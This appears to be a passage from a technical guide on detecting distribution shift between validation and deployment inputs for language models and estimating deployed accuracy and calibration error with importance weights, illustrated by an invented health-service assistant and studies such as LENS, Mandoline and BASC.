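Reading the target inputs that the classifier scores highest shows what is new about them. The scores are also a starting point for importance weights, because the classifier's odds give the likelihood ratio up to a known constant, as Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) note in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*.

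The test needs a fair amount of data, some of which must be used to train the classifier. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) therefore calls such tests unsuitable for small datasets. If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 94% chance of detecting the shift with 1,000 test inputs, but only 41% with 200. With millions of inputs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so testers should report the AUC as well as the p-value.

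A harmless shift can produce a high AUC. If the deployed app adds the same greeting to every prompt, the classifier can separate the sets perfectly even if the greeting has no effect on the answers. A low AUC that hides a harmful shift is more dangerous. If 2% of deployment inputs are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, the AUC cannot exceed 0.51, even if the model gets every new input wrong. *DriftGuard* (2026) criticises drift monitors for treating drift as a single property of the whole distribution. Repeating the test within user segments makes small changes easier to find, and choosing the segments is part of measuring worst-group accuracy.

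An AUC of 0.5 means only that this classifier found no difference. No comparison of unlabelled inputs can reveal concept shift, because the data does not include the correct answers.

### Comparing embeddings with MAUVE

MAUVE is a score designed to compare machine-written text with human text, but it can compare any two collections. As *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes, a language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings from both collections into a common set of clusters, and P and Q become the shares of each collection in each cluster. For values of λ between 0 and 1, the program forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

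( exp(−c × KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c × KL(P‖R)) ),

where c is a scaling constant. The area under the resulting curve is the MAUVE score. It is 1 for identical shares and approaches 0 as the collections move apart.

The software's guidance page, *MAUVE*, recommends using the score for comparisons under identical settings because its absolute value is less meaningful. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that the score depended on the number of texts and the number of clusters. With the usual one cluster per ten texts, it had not stabilized even at 5,000 texts.

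The score also depends on the embedding. If the embedding comes from the last token (word or piece of a word) in a model that reads left to right, the score can miss changes near the start of a text. Averaging over all the tokens avoids this, but Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score then fell almost to zero when they inserted meaningless tokens at a rate of 10%, so it could no longer distinguish moderate corruption from severe. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters were insensitive to several surface-level changes to text. The score might therefore understate a shift in spelling or punctuation, which could matter for second-language writers.

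Any of these scores needs a baseline. The tester randomly splits the source data into pairs of samples, matching the sample sizes in the real comparison, and calculates the score for each pair with the same settings. The spread of the results shows how much two samples differ when nothing has shifted. Guerdan and colleagues subtract this no-shift value from their distance measure because even samples from the same population have somewhat different embeddings.

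### The LENS study

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured the shifts between real sets of prompts and then tested models across the same shifts. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues collected by offering free access to ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat contains about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 opening prompts in English, along with the answers from OpenAI's models.

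The researchers paired source and target prompts in 192 settings:

- Across time, they cut the data into 12 successive blocks of equal size, which they call months, and tested models on later months than those in their training data (64 settings).
- Across user groups, they sorted IP addresses into eight groups by date of first use and prompts per day (56 settings).
- Across regions, they compared nine cities and states, including California, Paris and Tokyo (72 settings).

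The team fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of the 27 source training sets in these settings, producing 81 models. In every setting, they compared the source-trained model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target. Both models answered 100 target prompts that were not in the oracle's training data, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie, for a total of 57,600 comparisons.

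These are the averages over the three base models, with the results from the source-trained model's side:

| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Across user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Across regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random splits | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The 72 pairs of random splits varied by only about 0.01, so all three shifts are far larger than sampling noise. But larger shifts did not always bring more frequent losses. User groups shifted least but had losses almost as often as regions, which shifted most. The choice of MAUVE does not explain this, because the study's three other measures also put user groups closest to the source and regions furthest away. Those measures are based on the typicality of prompts, their probability under the fine-tuned model, and overlapping word sequences.

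LENS averages embeddings over all the tokens in a prompt, and Kornhardt and colleagues found that scores calculated this way drop quickly towards zero. The score of 0.05 may therefore exaggerate how much further apart the regions are. It does not necessarily mean that the shift is ten times as large as one that scores 0.5.

The time results are also hard to compare with the others. The oracle for month 7 trained on prompts from every month up to the seventh, including the months used to train the source-trained model. In the comparisons across user groups and regions, the two models shared no source of prompts. The shared months could account for much of the lower loss rate across time.

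MAUVE was more informative within one kind of shift. As the gap between training and test months grew, the score tended to fall and the loss rate tended to rise. Among regions, Tokyo and California had an unusually high MAUVE of 0.54. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons, compared with an average of 88% across regions. MAUVE may therefore help a team choose which of several new regions to test first, but it cannot replace labelled answers from any of them.

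### What a loss rate measures

A loss rate of 88% means that the judge preferred the other model's answer on 88% of prompts, by however small a margin. It does not measure how far accuracy fell, because the judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail as well as accuracy. Suppose the invented assistant, which is right on 80% of deployment questions, is compared with a rival that is right on the same questions but always writes a little more clearly. The assistant could lose every comparison even though the two are equally accurate.

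LENS also compares two models on the target, whereas a fall in accuracy shows how much worse one model does on the target than on the source. Its loss rates indicate how often training on target prompts would have produced a preferable answer. Seegmiller and Preum's main figure, a 73% loss, is the average of these rates, so it cannot be compared with the accuracy losses measured on blood cells or satellite images.

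Wins of only 1 or 2% are surprisingly rare for two models built from the same base. The settings for user groups and regions include every pairing in both directions, so the results cannot simply reflect better training data from a few groups. Repeated templates are a possible cause. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that high-volume users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle could have trained on near copies of its test prompts. The judge could also have favoured one position, even though it was instructed to ignore the order of the answers. Swapping the answers and adding a second judge, preferably human, would test this.

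The 14-billion-parameter model lost slightly more often across user groups than the 7-billion one from the same family (89% against 88%), so size showed no sign of helping within this range. This result is weak evidence about much larger general-purpose assistants, which learn from far more varied prompts. It applies more directly to a small model that a company fine-tunes for one set of customers and then offers to another.

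WildChat is an unusual target, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its typical ones. Changes in the service may also explain some of the shift in its prompts over time. Zhao and colleagues suspended the GPT-4 version for lack of money, and it received no traffic from July to October 2023. A tester could check for this effect by comparing prompts sent to the same model in different months, since WildChat records which model answered each conversation.

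## Estimating importance weights and checking them

An AUC or a MAUVE score measures how far the deployment inputs have moved from the validation inputs, but not how much accuracy the model has lost. A tester can estimate that drop from the existing validation labels by using importance weights. Each labelled example counts in proportion to how common its kind is in the deployment data relative to the validation data. Pollsters similarly give young respondents more weight when too few of them answer a survey.

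### The weighting identity

Let ℓ(x, y) be any score for the model's answer to input x when the right answer is y, such as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score on the target is

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) Q(y | x) ℓ(x, y), summed over all x and y.

Under covariate shift, Q(y | x) equals P(y | x), so the second can replace the first. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then gives

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ p(x) P(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x, y) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(x, y)].

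The target average is therefore the source average of the score multiplied by w(x). Dividing by p(x) requires the second assumption, overlap, which means that every kind of input found in the target must also occur in the source. If some kind does not, the sum on the right leaves it out, and no choice of weights can correct for the omission. The identity still holds when some source inputs never occur in the target, but those inputs get a weight of zero, so their labels are wasted.

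The model must also stay the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, require its output to be a fixed function of the complete input, including any random seed. Changing the system prompt after validation would break this condition.

In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) credit Shimodaira with proposing these weights in 2000 to fit a model for the target under covariate shift. In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues applied them to cross-validation, which scores a model on held-out data.

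For the invented assistant, the weights are 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 for group A, 0.30 / 0.15 = 2 for B and 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 for C. The 1,000 validation questions have a total weight of 400 + 300 + 300 = 1,000, and the ones answered correctly have a weight of 380 + 240 + 180 = 800. Without any labelled deployment questions, the estimated accuracy in deployment is 800 / 1,000 = 80%.

### From a classifier's odds to weights

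Counting how often each input occurs works for three groups, but not for long texts or photographs, which almost never repeat. The classifier that tells source from target avoids this problem because its odds are proportional to q(x) / p(x).

1. Mix the n_s labelled source inputs with n_t unlabelled target inputs, and record which are which.
2. Split the mixture into, say, five folds. For each fold, train the classifier on the other four and use it to predict the probability c(x) that each held-out input came from the target. Predictions on its own training inputs would be too confident.
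3. Check that these probabilities are calibrated. Of the inputs with c(x) near 75%, about three quarters should come from the target. If they don't, rescale the probabilities.
4. Convert the odds to a weight for each source input: ŵ(x) = (n_s / n_t) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).
5. Note the average weight, then divide every weight by it so that the new average is 1.

The factor n_s / n_t corrects for the difference in size between the two sets. In the mixture, target and source inputs of kind x occur in the ratio n_t q(x) to n_s p(x), so the raw odds are too high if there are more target than source inputs. Wang and colleagues instead repeat random examples from the smaller set until the sizes match, which makes the factor 1.

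Suppose the health service mixes its 1,000 validation questions with 500 from deployment. Group C then has 50 source questions and 150 target questions. A calibrated classifier gives each question in C a 75% probability of coming from deployment. That is odds of 3, which the correction doubles to a weight of 6. An overconfident classifier that gave a probability of 90% would produce odds of 9 and a weight of 18. Both classifiers make the same guess about every question in C, so measuring classification accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the weights is at most (M + 1)⁴ times that of the probabilities, where M is an upper limit on the weights. With M = 6, this worst-case factor is 2,401. Small errors in the probabilities can become much larger errors in the weights when the weights are large.

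### Embeddings or a few written rules

The classifier needs a numerical description of each input. For text or images, the obvious choice is an embedding from a pretrained network, which can pick up differences that nobody thought to list. But it also picks up differences that don't affect the answers. For example, if every deployed prompt had a greeting added, every source question would get a weight near zero.

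*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having people write slicing functions, which are short rules that return yes or no for each input, such as whether a review contains the word "not" or whether a comment mentions "man" or "men". The weights depend only on these results, so a greeting that no rule tests for does not affect them.

Ten such rules have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a small dataset has too few examples to estimate how often each combination occurs. Mandoline instead fits a formula for the weights with a term for each rule and for chosen pairs of rules. The fitted weights make "yes" answers to each rule as common in the weighted source data as in the target data. Users who know a rule's error rates can enter them to correct for its mistakes.

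Chen and colleagues compared three estimates of target accuracy with the true value. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| Shift | Unweighted source score | Classifier on model features | Slicing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: blurry photographs rise from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments: new mix of identity groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs: one genre to many | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

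For the faces, the researchers created the shift and used the blur label as their only slice, so the slice described the shift completely. The sentence pairs are closer to practice. Their rules used the evaluated model's predicted class and uncertainty, and the estimate was still off by 3.6 points on average. The classifier did better on the comments, where its estimate was within 0.03 points.

A further test shows how much error a missing rule can cause. The target was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first. The second sentence doesn't follow in half of the HANS pairs, but in the source dataset, SNLI, this is true of only 1.7% of pairs with reused words. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source to create some overlap. With only a rule for reused words, the error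 was 16.9 points. Adding rules for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced it to 5.9. A language model fine-tuned to distinguish source from target had an error of only 1.2 points when used alone, and adding its prediction to the rules reduced the error to 0.6.

Written rules are a sensible start when the team knows what has changed, and the team can then use an embedding classifier to look for what the rules missed. A single attribute may be enough. For example, *CORA* (2026), a paper on software agents that operate phone apps, weights each example by how often its app appears in deployment relative to the calibration data. Omitting an attribute that affects accuracy can bias the estimate, because the attribute then acts as a hidden variable.

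### Fitting the ratio directly

Estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and dividing one by the other works poorly for inputs with many dimensions, because a small error in a tiny p(x) becomes a large error in the ratio. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, proposed fitting the ratio itself. Their method, KLIEP, looks for a function r(x) that makes r(x) p(x) as close as possible to q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to maximising

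the average of ln r(x) over the target inputs, while r(x) averages 1 over the source inputs.

For the assistant's three groups, the maximum is at exactly 0.5, 2 and 6. Other methods minimise the squared error of the ratio (LSIF) or match the averages of many features (kernel mean matching). On the sentence pairs, Chen and colleagues got errors of 5.5 points with the classifier, 5.7 with kernel mean matching and 6.4 with a version of LSIF, all using the same features. Changing the features to slices made far more difference than changing the fitting method.

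In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) estimated two densities with Importance Weighted Autoencoders. These neural networks compress each input to a few hidden variables and learn to reconstruct it, which also yields an estimate of how probable the input is. The team trained one on embeddings of the source prompts and another on embeddings of the target prompts, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. They cut off weights above the 90th percentile, then predicted how four CodeLlama models would score on one set of programming tasks from their scores on another (the sets had 1,140 and 992 tasks).

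The average error was 1.1 points on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. For pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, the errors were 2.1 and 2.2 points, but the team tested only the smallest model. When both sets had 100 prompts, the CodeBLEU errors ranged from 6 to 17 points.

The comparison omits an unweighted source average, so it is hard to tell how much the weights helped. One of the alternatives, a maximum-entropy model, may have come close to that average. When the two sets swapped roles, its errors changed sign but hardly changed in size, as would happen if its weights were all nearly equal. Its average error was 1.7 points. If the unweighted average would have scored roughly the same, the autoencoder's 1.1 is only a modest improvement. Shi and colleagues also tried four other cut-offs, where the autoencoder's average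 error was between 2.2 and 2.8 points, and they chose the 90th percentile after seeing these results.

Adil and Blasiok (2026) describe theoretical guarantees for covariate shift as sparse. Their paper, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, provides some for estimating an average over the target distribution from labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples.

### What the weighted sample is worth

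Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few examples count for a large part of it. The effective sample size gives a rough measure of the loss:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

For the assistant, the squared weights add up to 800 × 0.25 + 150 × 4 + 50 × 36 = 2,600. Weighting therefore reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 questions to 1,000,000 / 2,600, or about 385.

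The standard error can be worked out from the groups. With β_g as group g's share of the deployment questions and n_g as its number of validation questions,

standard error = √( Σ β_g² × acc_g × (1 − acc_g) / n_g ) = 2.3 percentage points.

A random sample of about 300 freshly labelled deployment questions would also have a standard error of 2.3 points, using √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). The effective sample size is larger, at 385, because it is calculated as if every answer were equally noisy. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is acc × (1 − acc), which is 0.05 in group A, 0.16 in B and 0.24 in C. The heaviest weights fall on C, the noisiest group, and its 50 questions contribute 80% of the variance of the estimate.

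If the service can afford 300 new labels, it should probably buy them. They would give the same precision as the weighted estimate without assuming covariate shift or overlap, or depending on the quality of the weights. A smaller budget is best spent on group C, where another 150 labelled questions would reduce the standard error of the weighted estimate from 2.3 to 1.5 points.

The standard error of 2.3 points is correct if the deployment shares are known exactly. If the team estimated them from 500 deployment questions, it rises only to 2.4. Weights from a classifier are less certain than shares of three groups, and the simplest way to include their uncertainty is to resample both datasets many times and refit the classifier each time.

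### Trading variance for bias

The variance of a weighted score depends on how different P and Q are. Wang and colleagues give a bound in terms of the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. For a score between 0 and 1 with target average R,

Var(w ℓ) ≤ d × R^(1 − 1/α) − R², where d = [E_Q(w^α)]^(1/α) and α ≥ 1.

Here d is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order α + 1. At α = 1, d is the average weight of a target input, which for the assistant is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.6. Dividing 1,000 by 2.6 gives the effective sample size of 385 again.

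When the inputs differ in several independent ways, the values of d multiply. Ten such attributes, each with a d of only 1.3, have a joint d of 13.8, which would leave about 70 effective examples out of 1,000. This is one reason weights based on hundreds of embedding dimensions are often unstable.

Clipping limits the damage by replacing every weight above a ceiling with the ceiling. Flattening raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 ignores the shift and λ = 1 applies the full correction. Both move the estimate back towards the source score. For the assistant, after rescaling the weights to average 1, they have these effects:

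| Weights for A / B / C before rescaling | Effective sample size | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 (unweighted) | 1,000 | 91.0% | 0.9 points |
| 0.71 / 1.41 / 2.45 (λ = 0.5) | 811 | 86.7% | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 / 2 / 3 (clipped at 3) | 578 | 83.5% | 1.7 points |
| 0.5 / 2 / 6 (full) | 385 | 80.0% | 2.3 points |

The true figure is 80%, so the estimate gets worse as the effective sample size rises. With 1,000 questions, clipping reduces the standard error by 0.6 points but adds 3.5 points of bias, which makes the estimate worse overall. With only 100 questions in the same proportions, the unclipped estimate would have a standard error of 7.3 points. The clipped estimate would have a typical error of 6.5 points, including bias, so clipping would be slightly better.

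No ceiling or power is right for every task. Zhang and colleagues average over several values of λ instead of picking one, though they do this to fit regression models, not to test a finished model. Wang and colleagues choose λ and the temperature together by minimising the estimated calibration error. That may help in adjusting a model, but in a test it would select the weights that make the model look best, so a tester should fix λ and the ceiling before looking at the results.

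Self-normalisation divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of examples. It keeps an estimated accuracy between 0 and 100%, and the bias it introduces shrinks quickly as the sample grows. If the assistant's weights were known in advance and the number of validation questions in each group were left to chance, the standard error would be 3.3 points when dividing by 1,000 and 2.5 points when dividing by the sum of the weights. Wang and colleagues point out that self-normalisation does not stop a few huge weights from dominating the total.

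A control variate is a quantity with a known average that tends to rise and fall with the estimate. The weights can play this part, since their true average over the source is 1. If they average 1.1 in one sample, that sample probably has too many heavily weighted questions, and the tester can correct for it:

corrected estimate = average of w ℓ + η × (average of w − 1), with η = −Cov(w ℓ, w) / Var(w).

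In the example, η is −0.59 and the standard error falls to 2.3 points. The correction adds no bias if η is fixed beforehand, and only a little if η is estimated from the same data. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, supplement a small number of trusted labels with control variates that are easier to obtain, such as another model's grades for every question. This made estimates of accuracy at given difficulty levels or in given subjects 2.7 to 11 times as efficient in their tests on eight benchmarks. They derived a version for deployment-weighted scores but did not test it.

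### High effective sample sizes that hid a failure

Afrin and Shihab tried to transfer a correction for a language model's stated confidence from one task to another, for example from mathematics to summarisation. They used a classifier on word counts to weight 24 source questions at a time. In the typical pair of tasks, the classifier separated source from target perfectly (AUC 1.0), yet the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The source questions were about equally unlike the target, so their weights were nearly equal after clipping and normalising. The weighted correction was no better than the unweighted one.

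The same program worked on an artificial shift that Afrin and Shihab built to have overlap. The mean squared error of the corrected confidence fell from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same as with the true weights. A programming error therefore probably didn't cause the failure on real tasks, and a lack of overlap in the word counts is a likely explanation.

A larger experiment had a related problem. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and collected answers from five systems. These were a base system (Llama 3.3 70B), a copy of it with a different random seed, a version with another system prompt, a larger Llama model and a deliberately unhelpful system. To estimate each system's average quality from the base system's answers alone, they weighted each answer by the probability that the system being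 evaluated would have written it, divided by the probability that the base system would.

For the three systems that really differed from the base, the raw weights had effective sample sizes below 1% of the sample. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights so that they rose or fell steadily with a cheap quality score, which raised the effective sample sizes above 80%. The weighted estimates still ordered only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, when guessing would get 50%. This may be because nearly equal weights give roughly the base system's own average, whichever system is being estimated. Having each system write fresh answers and grading them with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

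These weights were over model outputs, because every system received the same prompts and the distribution of answers changed. This is much harder than weighting inputs, since the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length and two systems may rarely write the same one. The 47% therefore doesn't estimate how well input weights work when the model stays fixed and only the mix of questions changes.

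Two of the findings do carry over to input weights. The copy of the base system should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but its raw weights gave only 26%. The probabilities themselves were therefore unreliable, and a comparison with no real difference was enough to expose it. Landesberg and Narayan also proved that coverage sets a floor on the standard error. If a region holds a share α of the target and β of the source, and the scores within it have a standard deviation of at least σ, then

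standard error ≥ σ α / √(β n).

For the assistant's group C, this is 0.49 × 0.30 / √(0.05 × 1,000), or 2.1 points. More labels from group C can get below this floor, but smoothing the weights can do so only by adding bias.

### Checks to run before using the estimate

A tester can run all but the last of these checks without labelling a single deployment input.

1. Look at the average weight before normalising. With good weights it is close to the share of the target that the source covers. If a new kind of question made up 10% of the assistant's deployment inputs and never occurred in validation, the raw weights would average 0.9. Normalising would hide this.
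2. Read the target inputs that the classifier is surest about, and look for similar ones in the source. If there are none, report their share and leave them out of the estimate. With 80% accuracy on the other 90% of questions, the assistant's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.
3. Compare the weighted source with the target on attributes that the classifier did not use, such as length, language or product surface. Good weights bring these into line as well.
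4. Report the effective sample size for the whole set and for each important group, along with the share of the total weight held by the heaviest 1% of examples.
5. Split the source at random and treat one half as the target. The weights should all be close to 1, and the estimate should match the ordinary score.
6. Build an artificial target by resampling the labelled source, for instance with six times as many questions from group C. The true accuracy on it is known, so the error of the weighted estimate can be measured directly.
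7. Repeat the estimate with other features, ceilings and values of λ. If accuracy moves from 80% to 87% when λ changes, report the range.
8. Label a small random sample from deployment. With 100 labels the standard error is about 4 points, so only a disagreement of 9 points or more with the weighted estimate would be clear evidence of a problem. This is the only check on the list that can detect changed answers.

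## Computing importance-weighted calibration error

The weighted estimate of the invented assistant's accuracy in deployment is 80%. The health service may also want to use the assistant's confidence, for example to show patients the confident answers at once and send the doubtful ones to a nurse. That works only if the confidence still matches the accuracy on the new mix of questions. Importance-weighted calibration error (IW-ECE) uses the old labels to estimate the gap between the two. Each validation question needs a weight w, the model's confidence c in its answer, and a mark y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

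### Getting a confidence from the model

When a model picks from a fixed list, its confidence is the probability it gives to the option it picks. Image classifiers work this way, and so can language models on multiple-choice questions. This probability depends on how long the model is trained. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while fine-tuning it on school science questions. Its calibration error on validation questions reached a minimum early on and then rose, while its accuracy improved only slightly. A team that selects the most accurate version may therefore end up with an overconfident model.

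An answer in free text has no fixed list of alternatives, so testers use one of three substitutes.

Token probability comes from the model's own output. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.60. Testers usually take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.95. Neither number is the probability that the answer is right, since a model can phrase one correct answer in many ways. With a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, the tester also has to choose whether to average over the whole response or only the final answer.

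Stated confidence is the percentage a model writes when asked how confident it is. Evaluators can collect it without access to token probabilities, but it can vary with the wording of the request.

Agreement among samples measures confidence as the share of repeated attempts that match the answer given to the user. If 83 of 100 further attempts match, the confidence is 83%. Generating these attempts takes a lot of compute, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will have 100% confidence in it.

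An agent works through a task in many steps and can report its confidence at each one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks, so early and late steps need separate calibration figures.

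Whichever signal the tester chooses, it has to be the one that the deployed product will use, with the same prompt and sampling settings.

### Marking free-text answers

Calibration error is computed from the grader's marks, so marking errors look like miscalibration. If a grader rejects one in twenty correct answers because of their wording, the assistant's measured accuracy on the validation questions falls from 91% to about 86%, and the assistant appears overconfident even if it is calibrated.

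Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used rules to decide automatically whether two answers agree, and the same rules suit comparisons with a reference answer. Mathematics answers had to match exactly. For other questions they used two-way entailment, in which a second model judges whether each answer implies the other, so "Paris" and "the French capital, Paris" would count as the same answer. Replacing entailment with simple string matching made no significant difference to their results, but their questions had short answers. Advice to a patient runs to several sentences and may be partly right, so someone has to write down in advance what counts as right and how to mark a refusal.

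Weighting makes some marking errors affect the estimate much more than others. One wrong mark in the assistant's group C, which has a weight of 6, can move the estimate by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.05 in group A. A tester who can check only some of the marks by hand should start with the questions with the largest weights.

### Confidence signals under a change of language

Zollo and colleagues also compared these confidence signals with their own method, BASC, which doesn't need the correct answers. The model answers each question in an unlabelled set twice, and the program records only whether the two answers agree. One such result is weak evidence about a single question, but over many questions with similar confidence scores, the share of agreements estimates how often the model repeats itself. BASC uses isotonic regression to fit a rising step function from the score to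 this share. Once fitted, it needs only one answer per question. The score can be the token probability or a learned score that a small regression computes from the model's internal state.

The study covered nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the language shift, the team took mathematics problems in eight languages and divided the languages into two groups in four different ways, such as Romance languages against the rest. They fitted BASC on one group, tested it on the other, and then swapped them. They also tried shifts between sets of mathematics problems and between sets of general questions. These are the average calibration errors (ECE):

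| Confidence signal | No shift | New languages | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| BASC, from token probability | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC, learned score | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |

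In new languages, BASC with a learned score had an error of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. The 0.14 measures how poorly token probabilities match accuracy on these problems. It isn't evidence that the shift damaged them, because nobody had fitted them to the first group of languages. Only the BASC scores were fitted to source data, and that fit can fail under a shift. The version of BASC built on token probabilities had the lowest error of the five without a shift, but it did worse than the raw probabilities on a new set of mathematics problems.

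Agreement among 100 samples did best under every shift, but it was still off by 14 points on new question sets, where models more often repeat a wrong answer. Stated confidence did worst on average over the three kinds of shift, even though the team had picked the best of ten prompts for it. The models tested were small, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones behind most assistants.

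Zollo and colleagues had labels for the target questions and could use ordinary ECE. IW-ECE is for testers who have no such labels.

### Putting the weights inside the bins

A bin's accuracy and its average confidence are both sums divided by the number of examples in the bin. That number cancels in the formula for ordinary ECE, leaving

ECE = (1 / n) × Σ_m | Σ (y_i − c_i) |,

where the inner sum runs over the examples in bin m. Each right answer adds 1 − c to its bin's total, and each wrong one subtracts c.

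On the target, the quantity needed for each bin is the average of y − c over all inputs, counting inputs outside the bin as zero. This is an average of a score that every example has by itself, so the weighting identity applies to it. Under covariate shift and with overlap, the source average of w × (y − c) over the same bin has the same expected value. The tester adds up these weighted differences in each bin, takes the absolute value, adds the bins together and divides by the total weight:

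IW-ECE = Σ_m | Σ w_i (y_i − c_i) | / Σ w_i.

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary ECE. The weighted errors in each bin have to be summed before taking the absolute value, so that positive and negative errors can offset each other.

In the invented example, let the assistant give every answer a confidence of either 95% or 70%, so that there are two bins. The counts of right answers are as follows:

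| Group | Weight | Right at 95% | Right at 70% | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine | 0.5 | 680 of 700 | 80 of 100 | 95% | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| B: multi-part | 2 | 86 of 100 | 34 of 50 | 80% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| C: second-language | 6 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 60% | 85% | 25% |

If the 700 answers to routine questions in the high bin were calibrated, 665 of them would be right. The actual number is 680, so group A contributes +15. The other contributions work in the same way:

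| Bin | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, unweighted | +15 | −9 | −8.5 | −2.5 |
| 70%, unweighted | +10 | −1 | −4 | +5 |
| 95%, weighted | +7.5 | −18 | −51 | −61.5 |
| 70%, weighted | +5 | −2 | −24 | −21 |

The ECE on the validation questions is (2.5 + 5) / 1,000, or 0.75%. The IW-ECE is (61.5 + 21) / 1,000, or 8.25%.

The assistant looks almost perfectly calibrated in validation because its underconfidence on routine questions cancels its overconfidence on the rest. In deployment, there are too few routine questions to balance the others, and answers given with 95% confidence are right only 87% of the time. For a patient who relies on these answers, about one in eight will be wrong instead of one in twenty.

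IW-ECE can hide the same kind of cancellation in the target. Suppose the developers lower the two confidence levels to 86.6% and 62.2%, the weighted accuracies of the two bins. IW-ECE drops to zero, but the assistant is still overconfident by 17 points on questions from second-language writers. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) searches automatically for miscalibrated subsets like this and compares calibration in the worst of them with overall calibration on held-out data. When the difference was large, the subset often made up a sizeable share of the test set.

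### Why ECE is not an average of losses

Wang and colleagues gave the measure its name, which they abbreviate to IWECE. They define ordinary ECE correctly, bin by bin. To carry it over to the target they then write, with φ for the model,

E_Q[ L(φ(x), y) ] = E_P[ w(x) × L(φ(x), y) ],

and put ECE in the place of L. The equation is true of any loss that has a value for a single example. ECE has none, because the effect of an answer depends on the other answers in its bin. In the assistant's low bin, one more right answer would raise the unweighted ECE, since accuracy there is already higher than confidence. The same answer would lower the IW-ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, remark that ECE "is not a proper expectation" and prefer to read the E as "estimated".

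This matters in practice because a programmer could turn the equation into code in several ways, which give the assistant very different results:

| What the weight multiplies | Result |
|---|---|
| Each answer's own gap, the absolute value of y − c | 24.65% |
| Each bin's unweighted gap | 1.0% |
| The ECE of the whole validation set | 0.75% |
| Each signed difference y − c, before the absolute value | 8.25% |

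Only the last is the calibration error on the target. The first is large even for a perfectly calibrated model. With the assistant's confidence levels, such a model would still have an average gap of 15% on the validation questions, because each answer is either right or wrong, never 95% right. The second and third leave out what happens inside the bins, which is the problem here.

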